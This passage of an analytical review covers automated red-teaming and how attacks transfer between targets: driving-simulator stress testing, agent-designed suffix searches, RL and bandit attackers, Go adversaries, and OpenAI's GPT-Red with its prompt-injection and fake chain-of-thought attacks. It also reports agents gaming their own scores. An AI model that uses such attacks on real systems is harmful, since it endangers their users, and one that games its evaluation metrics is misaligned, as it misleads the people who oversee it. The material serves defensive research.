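Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, first searched a low-fidelity simulator, which takes less compute, and used the collision they found to guide a search in a high-fidelity one. The guided search starts a few moments before the collision, learns to cause it from there, and then starts from earlier and earlier points. The disturbances that caused the first collision may not cause one in the high-fidelity simulator, but the search can vary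 them, so it only needs a similar collision to exist there.

The scenario was a car approaching a pedestrian at a crossing. The table gives how many simulation steps each search took to find a failure. A *policy* here is the learned rule for choosing disturbances.

| Simplification in the cheap simulator | Steps in the cheap simulator | Costly simulator, direct search | Costly simulator, guided with a new policy | Costly simulator, guided with the old policy |
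|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer time steps | 25,600 | 44,800 | 19,760 | 15,230 |
| Rounded numbers | 57,200 | 46,800 | 13,320 | 2,840 |
| No tracking of the pedestrian | 112,000 | 44,800 | 18,600 | 2,750 |
| Much simpler perception | 100,000 | 135,000 | 6,330 | not possible |

With a new policy, the guided search needed between 4.7% and 44.1% as many steps in the slower simulator as the direct search. The largest saving came where the simulators differed most. But in three of the four cases, the guided search took more steps in total across both simulators than the direct search, so it saves time only if steps in the faster simulator are much faster. Koren and colleagues also report only one figure for each search, so it is unclear how much the results vary between runs.

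In a final test on DriveSim, a realistic simulator from Nvidia, the guided search found a failure in 4,060 steps, which took 10 hours. The test did not include a direct search for comparison, but at that speed 45,000 steps would take more than four days.

Reusing the old policy as well as the failure saved even more steps in the three cases where it was possible. But Koren and colleagues also saw searches that found nothing with the old policy and succeeded with a new one. They suggest that the old policy no longer varied its actions enough to explore, and recommend trying it first, then training a new one from scratch if it fails. They also warn that a search guided by failures from the faster simulator may miss failures that exist only in the slower one. Missing those failures matters little to a tester who wants one instructive example, but it could badly mislead someone estimating how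 often the car will crash.

Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, studied the same trade-off across successive versions of a simulated car and of an agent moving around a grid. In one set of tests, each version was safer than the last. In another, the versions were about equally capable but failed in different ways. The simplest approach retrained only the last layer of the network used to search the previous version. This gave the search a much better start, but in three of the four sets of tests it usually ended up worse than a search that started from scratch.

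A more selective approach worked better. It kept the networks from all earlier versions, trained a new one alongside them, and combined their estimates of how useful each disturbance would be:

estimate = *w*₀ × new network + *w*₁ × old network 1 + … + *w*ₖ × old network *k*

The weights add up to 1 and depend on the situation, so the search can use an old network where it helps and ignore it elsewhere. When each version of the car improved on the last, reusing the old networks sometimes cut the training steps by more than a factor of ten. When the grid agents failed in different ways, reuse took longer than starting from scratch. Having the search also learn to translate each old network's inputs and outputs to the new case fixed this, cutting the steps by up to half.

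Using more than one source seems to help with driving failures too. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) tests a lane-keeping system in two general-purpose simulators and prioritizes failures that occur in both. The two simulators together predicted failures on a third platform, a digital twin of the vehicle, better than either did alone.

### Attack algorithms designed by AI agents

The suffix searches described earlier are also procedures that a tester can rerun on each target. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents designed new ones by writing and revising the program that searches for a suffix. The agents started with 33 published methods, and most of their improvements came from combining and tuning these. Other recent systems, such as GOAT and X-Teaming (both 2025), instead use a language model to write the attack text itself.

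In the main experiment, the agents developed their algorithms on three models with about 7 billion parameters each: Qwen 2.5, Llama 2 and Gemma. The algorithms had to make a model produce ten random tokens. Because this task had no connection to jailbreaks or other harmful behaviour, an algorithm could not succeed by exploiting the way models refuse. The researchers then tested the best algorithms on Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Meta had trained specifically to resist prompt injections. The goal this time was to make the model output one particular word instead of following the user's instruction.

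The best algorithms succeeded on all 50 test instructions, while the best earlier method, after automatic tuning, succeeded on 41 (82%). With only 50 tests, the true success rate could be about 94% even with a perfect score. On an 8-billion-parameter version of the same model, the best rate was 92%.

For each instruction, the algorithm searched for a new suffix on the 70-billion-parameter model rather than reusing suffixes from the small models. It had white-box access and a large computing budget. The experiment shows that a search procedure can transfer to a larger, specially defended model and a different task. It gives no evidence that someone without the weights could attack a closed model this way, and fixed suffixes have mostly transferred poorly to closed models.

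Part of the advantage over earlier methods may come from how the researchers tuned those methods. The automatic tuning used only Qwen, whereas the main agent switched to a new model whenever its progress stalled. The target was also somewhat related to the development models, since Meta built it from Llama 3.3, a later generation of Llama 2.

The results on random tokens vary as much between models as ordinary fuzzers' results vary between programs. For each model, the table compares one of the two agent-designed algorithms with the best average results against the best earlier method for that model. The figures are average losses on new random targets, and lower is better.

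| Model | Used in development? | Agent-designed algorithm | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | yes | 0.27 | 2.24 |
| Llama 2 7B | yes | 4.49 | 3.05 |
| Gemma 7B | yes | 2.33 | 2.44 |
| Gemma 2 2B | no | 1.41 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3 8B | no | 0.77 | 2.01 |

The comparison favours the earlier methods because it uses the best of them for each model, chosen after the results were known. No single earlier method averaged a loss below 2.51 across the five models, while the agent-designed algorithm averaged 1.85. But the new algorithm did worse than the best earlier method on two of the five models, including one on which the agent had developed it.

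The agents' work also showed that a search's measure of progress can be misleading. In a separate experiment on a safety filter from OpenAI, the agents developed algorithms on a single harmful request. The best algorithm succeeded on 80% of 40 new requests, compared with 48% for the best earlier method. Late in one run, however, the agent began to game its score, for example by trying many random starting points. Its score on the development request improved greatly, but its results on new requests did not.

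An agent running GPT-5.5 found a shortcut in the random-token task within eight attempts. The shortcut exploited a feature that all the random targets shared, so the agent's algorithm reached a lower loss on new random targets than any other agent's. On Meta-SecAlign-70B, where that feature did not help, the algorithm did worse than the best tuned earlier method. The agent's best algorithm without the shortcut had a much higher loss on random tokens but succeeded on 92% of the instructions.

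## Attackers trained against a single target

A fuzzer or a suffix search starts over on every target, but an attacker policy stores what it has learned in its weights, so a tester can train it against one model and then use it on another.

### How training works

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022) introduced the loop that most later work follows. A judge scores the target's reply to each input, and a learning algorithm then adjusts the attacker's weights to make high-scoring inputs more likely.

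"Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models" describes an attacker that wrote questions to draw offensive replies from a chatbot. Both were built on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, 3.7% of the attacker's half a million questions drew offensive replies. Afterward, over 40% of its questions did.

Many newer attackers learn by comparing several attempts at the same request. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), the attacker writes 16 attacks per request, each of which scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The algorithm then calculates

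advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of the 16 attacks succeed, each success has an advantage of about 2.6 and each failure about −0.4. Training makes attacks with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing, so it is hard to train against a very robust target from the start.

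### Why an attacker narrows

This kind of reward gives no credit for variety. Suppose one style of attack succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%. An attacker that alternates between them averages 55%, so training pushes it to use only the first, even if the second would have revealed a different failure. Luck can also affect which style the attacker settles on, because it uses a style more often after some early successes and so earns more rewards for it.

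Perez and colleagues expected this and added a penalty for moving too far from the original model:

loss = α × distance from original model + (1 − α) × reinforcement-learning loss

The word "invisible" appeared in 78% of the attacker's questions at α = 0.3, the setting that reached 40%. The attacker had learned to ask what someone would do if they were invisible, which often drew an offensive reply. At α = 0.4, the attacker succeeded less often, but its questions were about as varied and effective as those of paid human testers.

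A smaller repeat of the experiment, *No Offense Taken* (2023), found the same trade-off. Reinforcement learning raised the rate of offensive replies from 42% to 69% and a score for overlap between questions from 51 to 59. With a weaker starting attacker, training barely improved the success rate and did not make the questions more alike.

Tava measured the narrowing more closely by training an attacker and a defender against each other in three runs. The success rate of the attacker's first attempts against a fixed copy of the defender rose by 58 to 81 percentage points, while the average difference in meaning between attacks on the same request fell by 37% to 39%. The decline in variety was uneven, and in two runs variety first rose well above its starting level. The test used only 26 requests, and because it used a single kind of reward, it doesn't show whether a different one would have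 prevented the narrowing.

When an attacker narrows to mostly one style of attack, transfer becomes less predictable, but not necessarily worse. Nearly all its attacks may transfer if that style exploits a weakness that many models share, but almost none will if it exploits a quirk of the source model. *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes an attacker that OpenAI trained to test its models, reports that attacks from an early run were specialised to particular defenders and did not always transfer well. Training against many targets is one possible remedy.

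### A small network that chooses attacks

*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured transfer in both directions between two models and included an untrained baseline. The method starts with about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,300 jailbreak tactics that earlier researchers had collected. A network with 2,201 weights pairs one request with one tactic, and a language model, Mixtral, writes an attack from each pair. Only the network is trained.

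In each trial, the program draws 500 random pairs. For each pair, the network estimates the chance of success and how uncertain that estimate is. The program then draws a score at random from a normal distribution:

score ~ Normal(estimated success, uncertainty²)

The method uses the pair with the highest score. A pair can score highly because the network estimates that it will work well or because that estimate is uncertain. Mixtral writes the attack, the target replies, Llama Guard 2 scores the reply, and the network updates its estimates. Such methods are called *bandits*, after the problem of choosing which slot machines to play.

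Zymet and colleagues tested a "subtle" version that keeps exploring widely and an "aggressive" version that settles sooner on what works. They trained each version for 10,000 trials on Mistral-7B and, separately, on Llama-3-70B. They then ran the trained networks for 5,000 trials on the other model with no further learning (fixed transfer). The baseline chooses pairs at random. Success rates in the table are shares of trials.

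| Source and target | Version | Random pairs | Transferred | Trained on target | Retention | Gain retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Mistral | Subtle | 25.2% | 31.2% | 36.3% | 86% | 54% |
| Llama to Mistral | Aggressive | 25.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% | 98% | 96% |
| Mistral to Llama | Subtle | 8.8% | 18.4% | 15.5% | 119% | 143% |
| Mistral to Llama | Aggressive | 8.8% | 25.4% | 45.0% | 56% | 46% |

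For the subtle version moved from Llama to Mistral, the two calculations are:

retention = 0.312 / 0.363 = 0.86

gain retained = (0.312 − 0.252) / (0.363 − 0.252) = 0.060 / 0.111 = 0.54

The two results differ so much because random pairs already work on Mistral a quarter of the time. Training the subtle version on Mistral added only 11 points to that baseline, and the version trained on Llama added 6. Subtracting the baseline makes little difference for the aggressive version, which added 31.5 points when trained on Mistral and 30.3 when transferred.

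The aggressive version probably transferred well to Mistral because it seems to have learned mainly what to ask for, and much less about how to ask. It concentrated on certain kinds of request but kept using a wide range of tactics, with about 480 different ones in every 500 successes on Mistral. Zymet and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that the targets guard some topics better than others. Chang and colleagues likewise found that, across their 150 models, some requests were easier to get answered than others. Some of the apparent transfer could also come from errors by Llama Guard 2, which judged both targets.

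Every figure for retention and gain retained is too high, because the rates for training on the target are averages over all 10,000 trials, including the early ones when the network had learned almost nothing, while the transferred networks had finished learning. For example, if the aggressive network had reached 65% on Mistral by the end of its training, the gain retained in the second row would be 76% instead of 96%. This also helps explain the 143%, since training on the target should normally be the best an attacker can do.

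The subtle version also had more successes to learn from on Mistral (3,626) than on Llama (1,552). Zymet and colleagues suggest that training on an easier target can reveal weaknesses in a harder one that would be hard to find through random attempts. Both transferred versions did at least twice as well as random pairs on Llama, which supports this. But a tester who can query the harder target is still better off training on it, because the aggressive version reached 45.0% that way and 25.4% by transfer. Part of that gap may come from the settings, since the aggressive version explored more when trained on Mistral than on Llama.

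The trained networks also chose tactics for 400 new requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. They succeeded on all of the requests with Mistral and 93.4% with Llama, but they had up to 150 tries per request. An attack with an independent 1.8% chance of success per try would also reach 93.4%, and random pairs had succeeded on 8.8% of tries with the original requests. This result is therefore little evidence of how much the training helped.

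### Longer conversations

The bandit can only choose among requests and tactics that people have already collected. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2025), in *There are Levels to It*, trained an attacker to conduct whole conversations. At each turn, a high-level policy writes a short instruction, such as what to ask about next, and a low-level policy turns it into a message. This division is called *hierarchical reinforcement learning*. The high-level policy earns

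reward = harmfulness of the target's reply − harmfulness of the attacker's message

where a guard model estimates both terms. The second term discourages messages that are openly harmful and so easy to refuse. Training also takes account of rewards later in the conversation, so an innocent question can be worthwhile if it leads to a harmful answer several turns later.

Belaire and colleagues trained the attacker against an open model with 8 billion parameters and tested it on larger models. The table shows the share of HarmBench requests that drew at least one harmful reply within 30 turns.

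| Attacker | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both levels | 95.0% | 86.5% | 55.0% |
| Low-level policy only | 35.0% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Best of seven other methods | 86.1% | 81.7% | 35.3% |

In a shorter, five-turn test, the attacker succeeded on 41.0% of requests to GPT-5.4-mini, compared with 20.0% for the next-best method. The attacker's weights stayed fixed, but it read each reply before writing its next message, so this is a mild form of adapted transfer.

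Retention and gain retained are unknown because the researchers did not train an attacker directly on any of the larger models. They tested an untrained version only on the 8-billion-parameter model, where it succeeded on 2.1% of requests in five turns, compared with 75.2% after training. The comparison with other methods still shows that the attacker is useful on models it was not trained against.

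The guard model both rewards the attacker and judges the replies, so some of the successes could be false alarms. False alarms are unlikely to explain all of the successes, since an attacker trained with a different guard model still succeeded on 62.2% of requests to the source model in the five-turn test.

### Small gains over an untrained attacker

Horal, Pina and colleagues (2025), in *RedTWIZ*, ran an untrained baseline on every target. They tried to get models to write malicious code or explain how to carry out cyberattacks. In one part of their system, a small network steers a Llama attacker by placing learned lists of numbers in front of the conversation. The attacker's own weights stay fixed. The first pair of columns shows results for a network trained only on conversations with Llama 3.1 8B. The second pair shows results for a test on malicious goals absent from the training data.

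| Target | Original goals, unsteered | Original goals, steered | New goals, unsteered | New goals, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.25% | 74.50% | 76.25% | 77.25% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 59.50% | 63.25% | 51.00% | 57.25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.75% | 40.25% | 30.50% | 33.50% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 75.25% | 75.75% | 66.25% | 70.25% |

Steering added only 1.25 points on the source model, so there was little to transfer. It added 0.5 to 3.75 points on the other three models with the original goals, and 1 to 6.25 points across all four models with the new goals. All the rates are multiples of 0.25 points, which would fit 400 conversations per rate. With samples of that size, a difference of three or four points could easily be chance. But steering did better in all eight comparisons, which suggests a small real effect. Claude 3 Haiku may not have been a new target in the test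 on new goals, because the researchers' best version of the network had also trained on conversations with it.

Another part of RedTWIZ shows that high raw success rates can hide a lack of transfer. Horal and colleagues collected conversation strategies by attacking Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then had a specially trained Llama attacker use them on several models. It succeeded 58% of the time on Sonnet, 85% on Llama 3.1 8B and 70% on Nova Pro, and the researchers concluded that the strategies transfer effectively. But the unsteered Llama attacker reached about 38%, 73% and 75% on the same three models. If the two tests used similar goals, the strategies and extra training added about 20 points on the source model, 12 on Llama and nothing on Nova Pro.

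### Adversaries that beat Go programs

Go is a cleaner test because the rules decide who wins, so there is no judge to fool. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker policy, or *adversary*, against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's network to predict its moves, but had no access to the weights.

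The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting far above human level, but it loses to amateurs. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It wins by luring KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

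An earlier adversary, which tricked KataGo into ending the game too soon, shows how a policy can specialise. It trained first against an older version of KataGo and then against the latest one. By the end, it beat the latest version almost every time, but its win rate against the older version had fallen from over 90% to about 22%. The older version was the weaker player, so the drop was not due to a stronger opponent.

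The ring-building adversary transferred poorly to other programs. Unchanged, it won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). These rates are still remarkable for such a bad player, since even the best humans almost never beat these programs. One reason they were not higher is that the adversary planned its moves by predicting KataGo's replies, and the other programs replied differently.

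People did much better with the same trap. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and learned to build the trap without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving it nine free moves at the start. He also beat Leela Zero, and other players have since used the trap against ELF OpenGo and several other programs.

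The adversary's moves depended on KataGo, but all these programs shared the weakness they exposed. A person could understand the trap, describe it and adapt the moves to a different opponent, which the fixed policy could not do. Someone who measured only how well the fixed policy transferred would have found win rates of 3.5% and 6.1%, and might have concluded that the programs had little in common. The low rates on Llama and Nova Pro in other experiments could be misleading in the same way, though only if someone can work out what the attacker has found.

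### Defences and new adversaries

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions where the trap was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against a version of KataGo using only a little search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the defended program, and it won 47% of 400 games against a version using much more search. The retrained adversary still built rings, but in a slightly different way.

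In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences, including a longer run of the developers' own defence. The numbers in brackets are *visits*, which measure how much the program searches before each move. More visits usually make the program harder to beat.

| Defended program | Original adversary | New adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo after more training on ring positions | 0% | 91% (512 visits), 65% (4,096 visits) |
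| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | a few per cent at most | 81% (512 visits), 42% (65,536 visits) |
| New program with a different architecture | 2.5% (512 visits) | 78% (65,536 visits) |

Each defence stopped the old adversary but failed against a new one. The win rates are not comparable between rows because the amount of search differs. For example, the adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096.

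Most of the new adversaries also used the ring trap. Several of them started from the original adversary, so they may have inherited it. But the one that won 81% of its games started from an early version that did not use the trap, and it still learned to build rings. This is good evidence that the weakness is in the target. The program with a different architecture had the same weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that it comes from training these programs by having them play against themselves.

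The adversary that won 91% of its games exploited a different weakness. It got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, then used a rule against repeating positions to stop KataGo from recovering. It too had started from the early version, which the researchers chose to encourage exploration. A tester who always begins with the latest successful attacker could miss such weaknesses.

In the nine-round experiment, new adversaries generally beat earlier versions of the program, while old adversaries lost to later versions. Jailbreaks show the same asymmetry, transferring better from robust models to less robust ones than the other way around. However, a stronger player is not always more robust. The older version of KataGo held out better than its stronger successor against an adversary trained on that successor.

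It is debatable whether the ring attacks all exploit a single weakness. The new adversaries varied the size of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. These differences are minor to a human player, who can defend against every version equally easily. But the defended networks had to learn each variation almost separately, so their developers faced something more like a series of different failures.

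## Attackers trained against many targets and goals

If training against one model on one kind of task makes an attacker narrow, training against more models and on more kinds of task might make it more general. Developers have varied both the attacker's goals and the models it attacks, then tested it on goals and software not used in training.

### Learning to pursue new goals

Most trained attackers earn rewards from a safety classifier that looks for offensive or dangerous text, so they get no practice at causing other failures, such as insecure code. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether practice on one set of goals helps with another. The NVIDIA researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, mostly to draw abusive or sexual text from a target. They left a set of goals out of training, mostly about code,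 such as making the target write malware, produce control codes that can interfere with a user's terminal, or import software packages that don't exist.

For each goal, Qwen3-235B, a model much larger than the attacker, uses a short description to write a list of specific examples, a list of ways to disguise such a request, and five yes-or-no questions for judging the target's reply. The attacker then receives one example and one disguise and writes the attack. In the best version of the training, a successful attack scored 1, a failed attack scored 0, and output too badly formatted to use scored −0.2. A tester can prepare a new goal in the same way from a description alone.

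For the training goals, a language model scored the replies using the five questions. For the withheld goals, the researchers used detectors from garak, NVIDIA's open-source testing toolkit. These detectors rely on programmed rules, such as searching for patterns in the text. The attacker had not trained on the detectors' results, so it could not have learned their particular errors. The table shows average success rates.

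| Attacker | Training goals | Withheld goals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without attack training | 33.9% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3-8B trained against Gemma 3 12B | 85% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-8B trained against a copy of itself | – | 37.8% |

Training against Gemma added 51 percentage points on the training goals but only 8.5 on the withheld goals. The difference in scoring could account for some of that gap. The untrained baseline model received the same examples and disguises, so the improvement on the withheld goals probably comes from training. Calculating how much of the gain carries over to those goals would require an attacker trained on them under the same conditions.

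The researchers judged the attacker trained against Gemma best overall because it did best on a validation set made from the training goals. But the attacker trained against a copy of itself gained about twice as much on the withheld goals. More training also helped less on withheld goals than on training goals. Three passes through the training data gave the best results on the training goals, while success on some withheld goals peaked earlier. Suffix searches that run too long overfit in a similar way. A developer who wants a general attacker therefore needs to set aside some goals for choosing between versions and others for testing the chosen version.

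Changing the target had a less consistent effect. Padmakumar and colleagues tested every attacker on both Qwen3-8B and Gemma. On the training goals, attackers trained against other models did worse on Gemma than on Qwen, but this pattern did not hold for the withheld goals. The difference on the training goals may just mean that Gemma was harder to attack.

On some withheld goals, neither the trained attackers nor the untrained model ever succeeded. The researchers traced this to the preparation step, which had changed the goals too much. For example, one goal was to make the target leak personal data through the web address of an image. The detector looked for an image in the reply, but the attacker's instructions did not make clear that one was required. These zero scores are therefore poor evidence about the attackers' skill, and they lower the averages for both trained and untrained attackers.

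The malware results are also hard to interpret. The detector checks only whether a reply contains code, not whether the code is harmful, and it missed some code in languages such as PowerShell. The target sometimes refused the exact request but wrote code for part of it, and the researchers note that it takes a security expert to judge how dangerous such a reply is.

This detector caused more problems in an earlier experiment, where the researchers trained attackers on one goal at a time and used the detectors' outputs as the reward. The malware attacker learned to ask for a "script for security purposes", which often produced some code and so counted as a success. When the researchers trained attackers on many goals with a language model as judge, they found few such shortcuts, and the attacks became more elaborate. Because both the goals and the reward had changed, it is unclear which change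 helped.

Training on many goals did not make the attacks more varied. Successful attacks from the best trained models were slightly more alike than those from the untrained model. The researchers tried adding a reward for attacks that differed from the untrained model's. In one configuration, this increased both variety and success on the withheld goals but slightly reduced success on the training goals. Training collapsed when they added the reward to the configuration that had worked best without it.

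### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

OpenAI's GPT-Red is a much larger attempt to train a general attacker, and it varies the targets as well as the goals. OpenAI trained it through *self-play*, in which an attacker and its defenders learn at the same time by competing. As the researchers acknowledge in the paper *GPT-Red*, others had already used self-play to train attackers and defenders built on language models, though on a much smaller scale. Each round works roughly as follows:

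1. The training program picks a defender model, an ordinary task such as answering an email, a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, and a harmful goal such as leaking a password.
2. The attacker drafts an attack, sends it to the defender and studies the result. It can revise and resend the attack a limited number of times before submitting a final version.
3. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by changing something a real outsider could not control. A rejected attack earns nothing.
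4. The defender meets the final attack while working on its task. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves the harmful goal, and the defender earns one if it resists and finishes the task.
5. The learning algorithm updates both models.

The attacker cannot see the defender's weights, but it has better access than most outsiders. It can usually read the user's latest message and the text that its attack will replace. After a query, it sometimes sees everything the defender did in response, and it often sees the probabilities the defender assigned to its tokens. It can also write programs that generate and test many versions of an attack. With the same number of queries, an untrained attacker did better by revising one attack in light of the defender's responses than by making independent attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of queries.

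OpenAI built most of the training scenarios from tasks it already used to teach its models ordinary skills, which gave it a wide range without having to design each one separately. In the simulations, GPT-Red attacked agents that browsed the web, read email and calendars, called other software or wrote code. Usually it could change only one piece of material, such as a search result or a file. Some scenarios required it to hide the attack in an image, and others were jailbreaks. OpenAI also included what it calls *direct prompt injections*, where a chatbot's user tries to override instructions from the developer. (It calls attacks hidden in outside material *indirect*.)

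GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained against a range of earlier models and GPT-5.5 itself. The training used roughly as much computing power as OpenAI had recently used for the reinforcement-learning stage of a production GPT-5 model. The researchers describe it as the largest documented safety training run.

### Why more than one defender matters

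The researchers ran several smaller experiments to see what makes an attacker general. In one, they saved copies of an attacker and a defender at different stages of self-play and matched them against each other. Later attackers were better at breaking nearly every version of the defender, including the early ones. By contrast, the first adversary against KataGo had become much worse at beating the older version of KataGo.

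When the researchers trained only the attacker and left the defender unchanged, the attacker improved mainly against that defender. It did worse against other defenders and was more likely to settle on a few kinds of attack. Self-play with a single defender, in which the defender also learns, often produced a narrow attacker too. The researchers give no figures for either result.

Training against several defenders could help because it rewards probing, at least if the attacker can query the defender before it submits an attack. Suppose one trick works 90% of the time on defender A and 10% on defender B, while another trick does the reverse. An attacker that only ever faces A can do well by always using the first trick. If it faces each defender half the time, always using that trick succeeds on only 50% of attempts, but first sending a test message to find out which trick the defender is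 vulnerable to can raise that to 90%.

To look for evidence of this, the researchers trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine fixed defenders, then tried the attacks it found for each defender on the other eight. The attacks did not always work on the others, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to individual defenders. A single universal attack should have worked on nearly all of them. On this view, the ability to find a weakness is what carries over to a new model, and a fixed-transfer test would mostly miss it.

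This is reasonable but indirect evidence. Some of the attacks may have failed by chance, since attacks often fail when rerun even on the same model. A more direct test would be to stop the attacker from querying the defender and see how much its success rate falls.

GPT-Red also found attacks that work widely with little tailoring. In the best-known, the "fake chain-of-thought" attack, outside text imitates the target's own reasoning, so the target treats the attacker's conclusions as its own. The researchers report that this style of attack works reliably on many models. OpenAI calls it a new class of attack, though another group found it independently, and forged reasoning was also the most successful tactic in the Gray Swan competition. GPT-Red therefore probably combines general tactics with the ability to work out which one suits a particular target.

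A set of attacks from its training run also transferred unchanged to several older GPT models that were not part of the run, the newest being GPT-5.2. The attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models as on later ones, which fits the usual pattern of better transfer to less robust models.

### Tests on new tasks and software

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from the Gray Swan competition, which differed from those in GPT-Red's training. OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios on its own systems, with GPT-5.1 as the target. According to OpenAI's announcement, also titled *GPT-Red*, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and people in 13%.

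The 13% can't be the share of the original scenarios in which at least one person succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues collected at most nine successful attacks per scenario for each model. They had 109 against GPT-5.1, so people must have succeeded in at least 13 of the 41 scenarios, or 32%. OpenAI's figure may be an average over individual human attacks, or it may come from a different selection of scenarios. If it is an average over individual attacks, the comparison includes the benefit GPT-Red gets from revising its attacks but not the benefit people get from trying again.

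The comparison with GPT-5.5 is more informative, because GPT-Red is GPT-5.5 with added attack training. When GPT-5.5 wrote attacks without querying the target, they did about as well as the human attacks. It did much better when it could query the target, so some of GPT-Red's lead over people comes from this access. But GPT-Red did better still. It tended to make more queries, and it also had a higher success rate after the same number of queries. This is good evidence that the training gave it a skill that carries over to new tasks.

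OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent that ran on GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-Red ran in different software from the software used in its training, and it could choose which task to attack next and apply what it had learned on one task to another. The researchers ran GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 three times each with the same software. Both made similar progress on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red solved harder ones. If the test had included only the easy tasks, GPT-Red would have had a high success rate even though its training made little difference on them.

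The last test was against a real agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Andon Labs, a company that tests agents, built it to talk to customers, set prices and order stock. GPT-Red received a description of the agent and practised on a close simulation of it, then used the resulting attack on the live agent. It posed as a trusted administrator to achieve all three of its goals: cutting an expensive item's price to $0.50, ordering a new item worth over $100 and offering it for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order.

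This shows that an attack developed in simulation can work on a live system, much as a failure found in a low-fidelity driving simulator can guide a search in a realistic one. But the result covers only one system, and OpenAI reports no comparison with attempts by a person or an untrained model. An attacker also wouldn't usually have such a close copy of the target to practise on.

### Training GPT-5.6 on the attacks

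OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, as it had used attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red to train several previous models. It rated a set of attacks by how often they worked over repeated trials, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half, and kept the stronger half for testing. It also withheld some collections of tasks from training and left out coding agents entirely.

The table shows how often different attacks succeeded on GPT-5.6. The range for the competition scenarios covers three versions of the model, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

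| Attacks | Could the attacker adjust to GPT-5.6? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | yes | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red in the competition scenarios | yes | 2.9–3.8% |
| Fake chain-of-thought attacks from an earlier attacker | no | 4.1% |
| Strong attacks and types of task withheld from training | no | 11% to just under 50% |
| Human attacks from the competition | no | 0% |

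The fake chain-of-thought attacks had succeeded about 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, so the improvement against them is very large. The human attacks never worked (the one apparent success was a scoring error), but people had developed them against older models and could not adjust them for GPT-5.6. GPT-Red, which could adjust its attacks, still succeeded in 3% to 4% of attempts in similar scenarios. The highest rates come from tests that include attacks chosen for their past success, so they are weak evidence of how often a typical attack would work.

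The 84% on GPT-5.1 and the under 4% on GPT-5.6 are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of scenarios and the second is an average over attempts. If every attempt had an independent 3.8% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about 54% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, as it was for repeated attacks on Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI notes that its tests leave out the additional safeguards in its products, so real attackers should succeed less often.

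A more serious concern is that OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 with GPT-Red, the same attacker that had produced GPT-5.6's training data. In the Go experiments, programs that could stop the old adversary still lost many games to new ones. GPT-Red is a harder test than the old Go adversaries because it can query its target and adjust, but it still relies on tactics it learned against earlier models. OpenAI's results do not include an attacker trained further against the finished GPT-5.6. That test would show whether the underlying weakness was gone or the model had only learned to resist GPT-Red.

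Successive GPT models also differ in many ways, so comparing them cannot show how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red. For cleaner evidence, the researchers ran a smaller experiment in which they trained defenders against an untrained attacker, an untrained attacker that could query the defender, and an attacker that learned through self-play. The defenders that improved fastest and ended up the most robust on tests withheld from training were those trained against the self-play attacker. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 kept its ordinary abilities. This matters because a model can easily resist injections by ignoring everything it reads, which would make it useless as an agent.

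### Other developers' models and later attackers

All the targets OpenAI names in these tests are its own models, which probably share much of their training data and methods. Attacks generally transfer better between related models. GPT-Red's ability to adjust may help it against Claude or Gemini, but the results cannot show how much. The most useful test would compare GPT-Red with GPT-5.5 on another developer's model, giving both the same number of queries. OpenAI has kept GPT-Red internal so that real attackers can't use it, which also prevents outside researchers from running that test.

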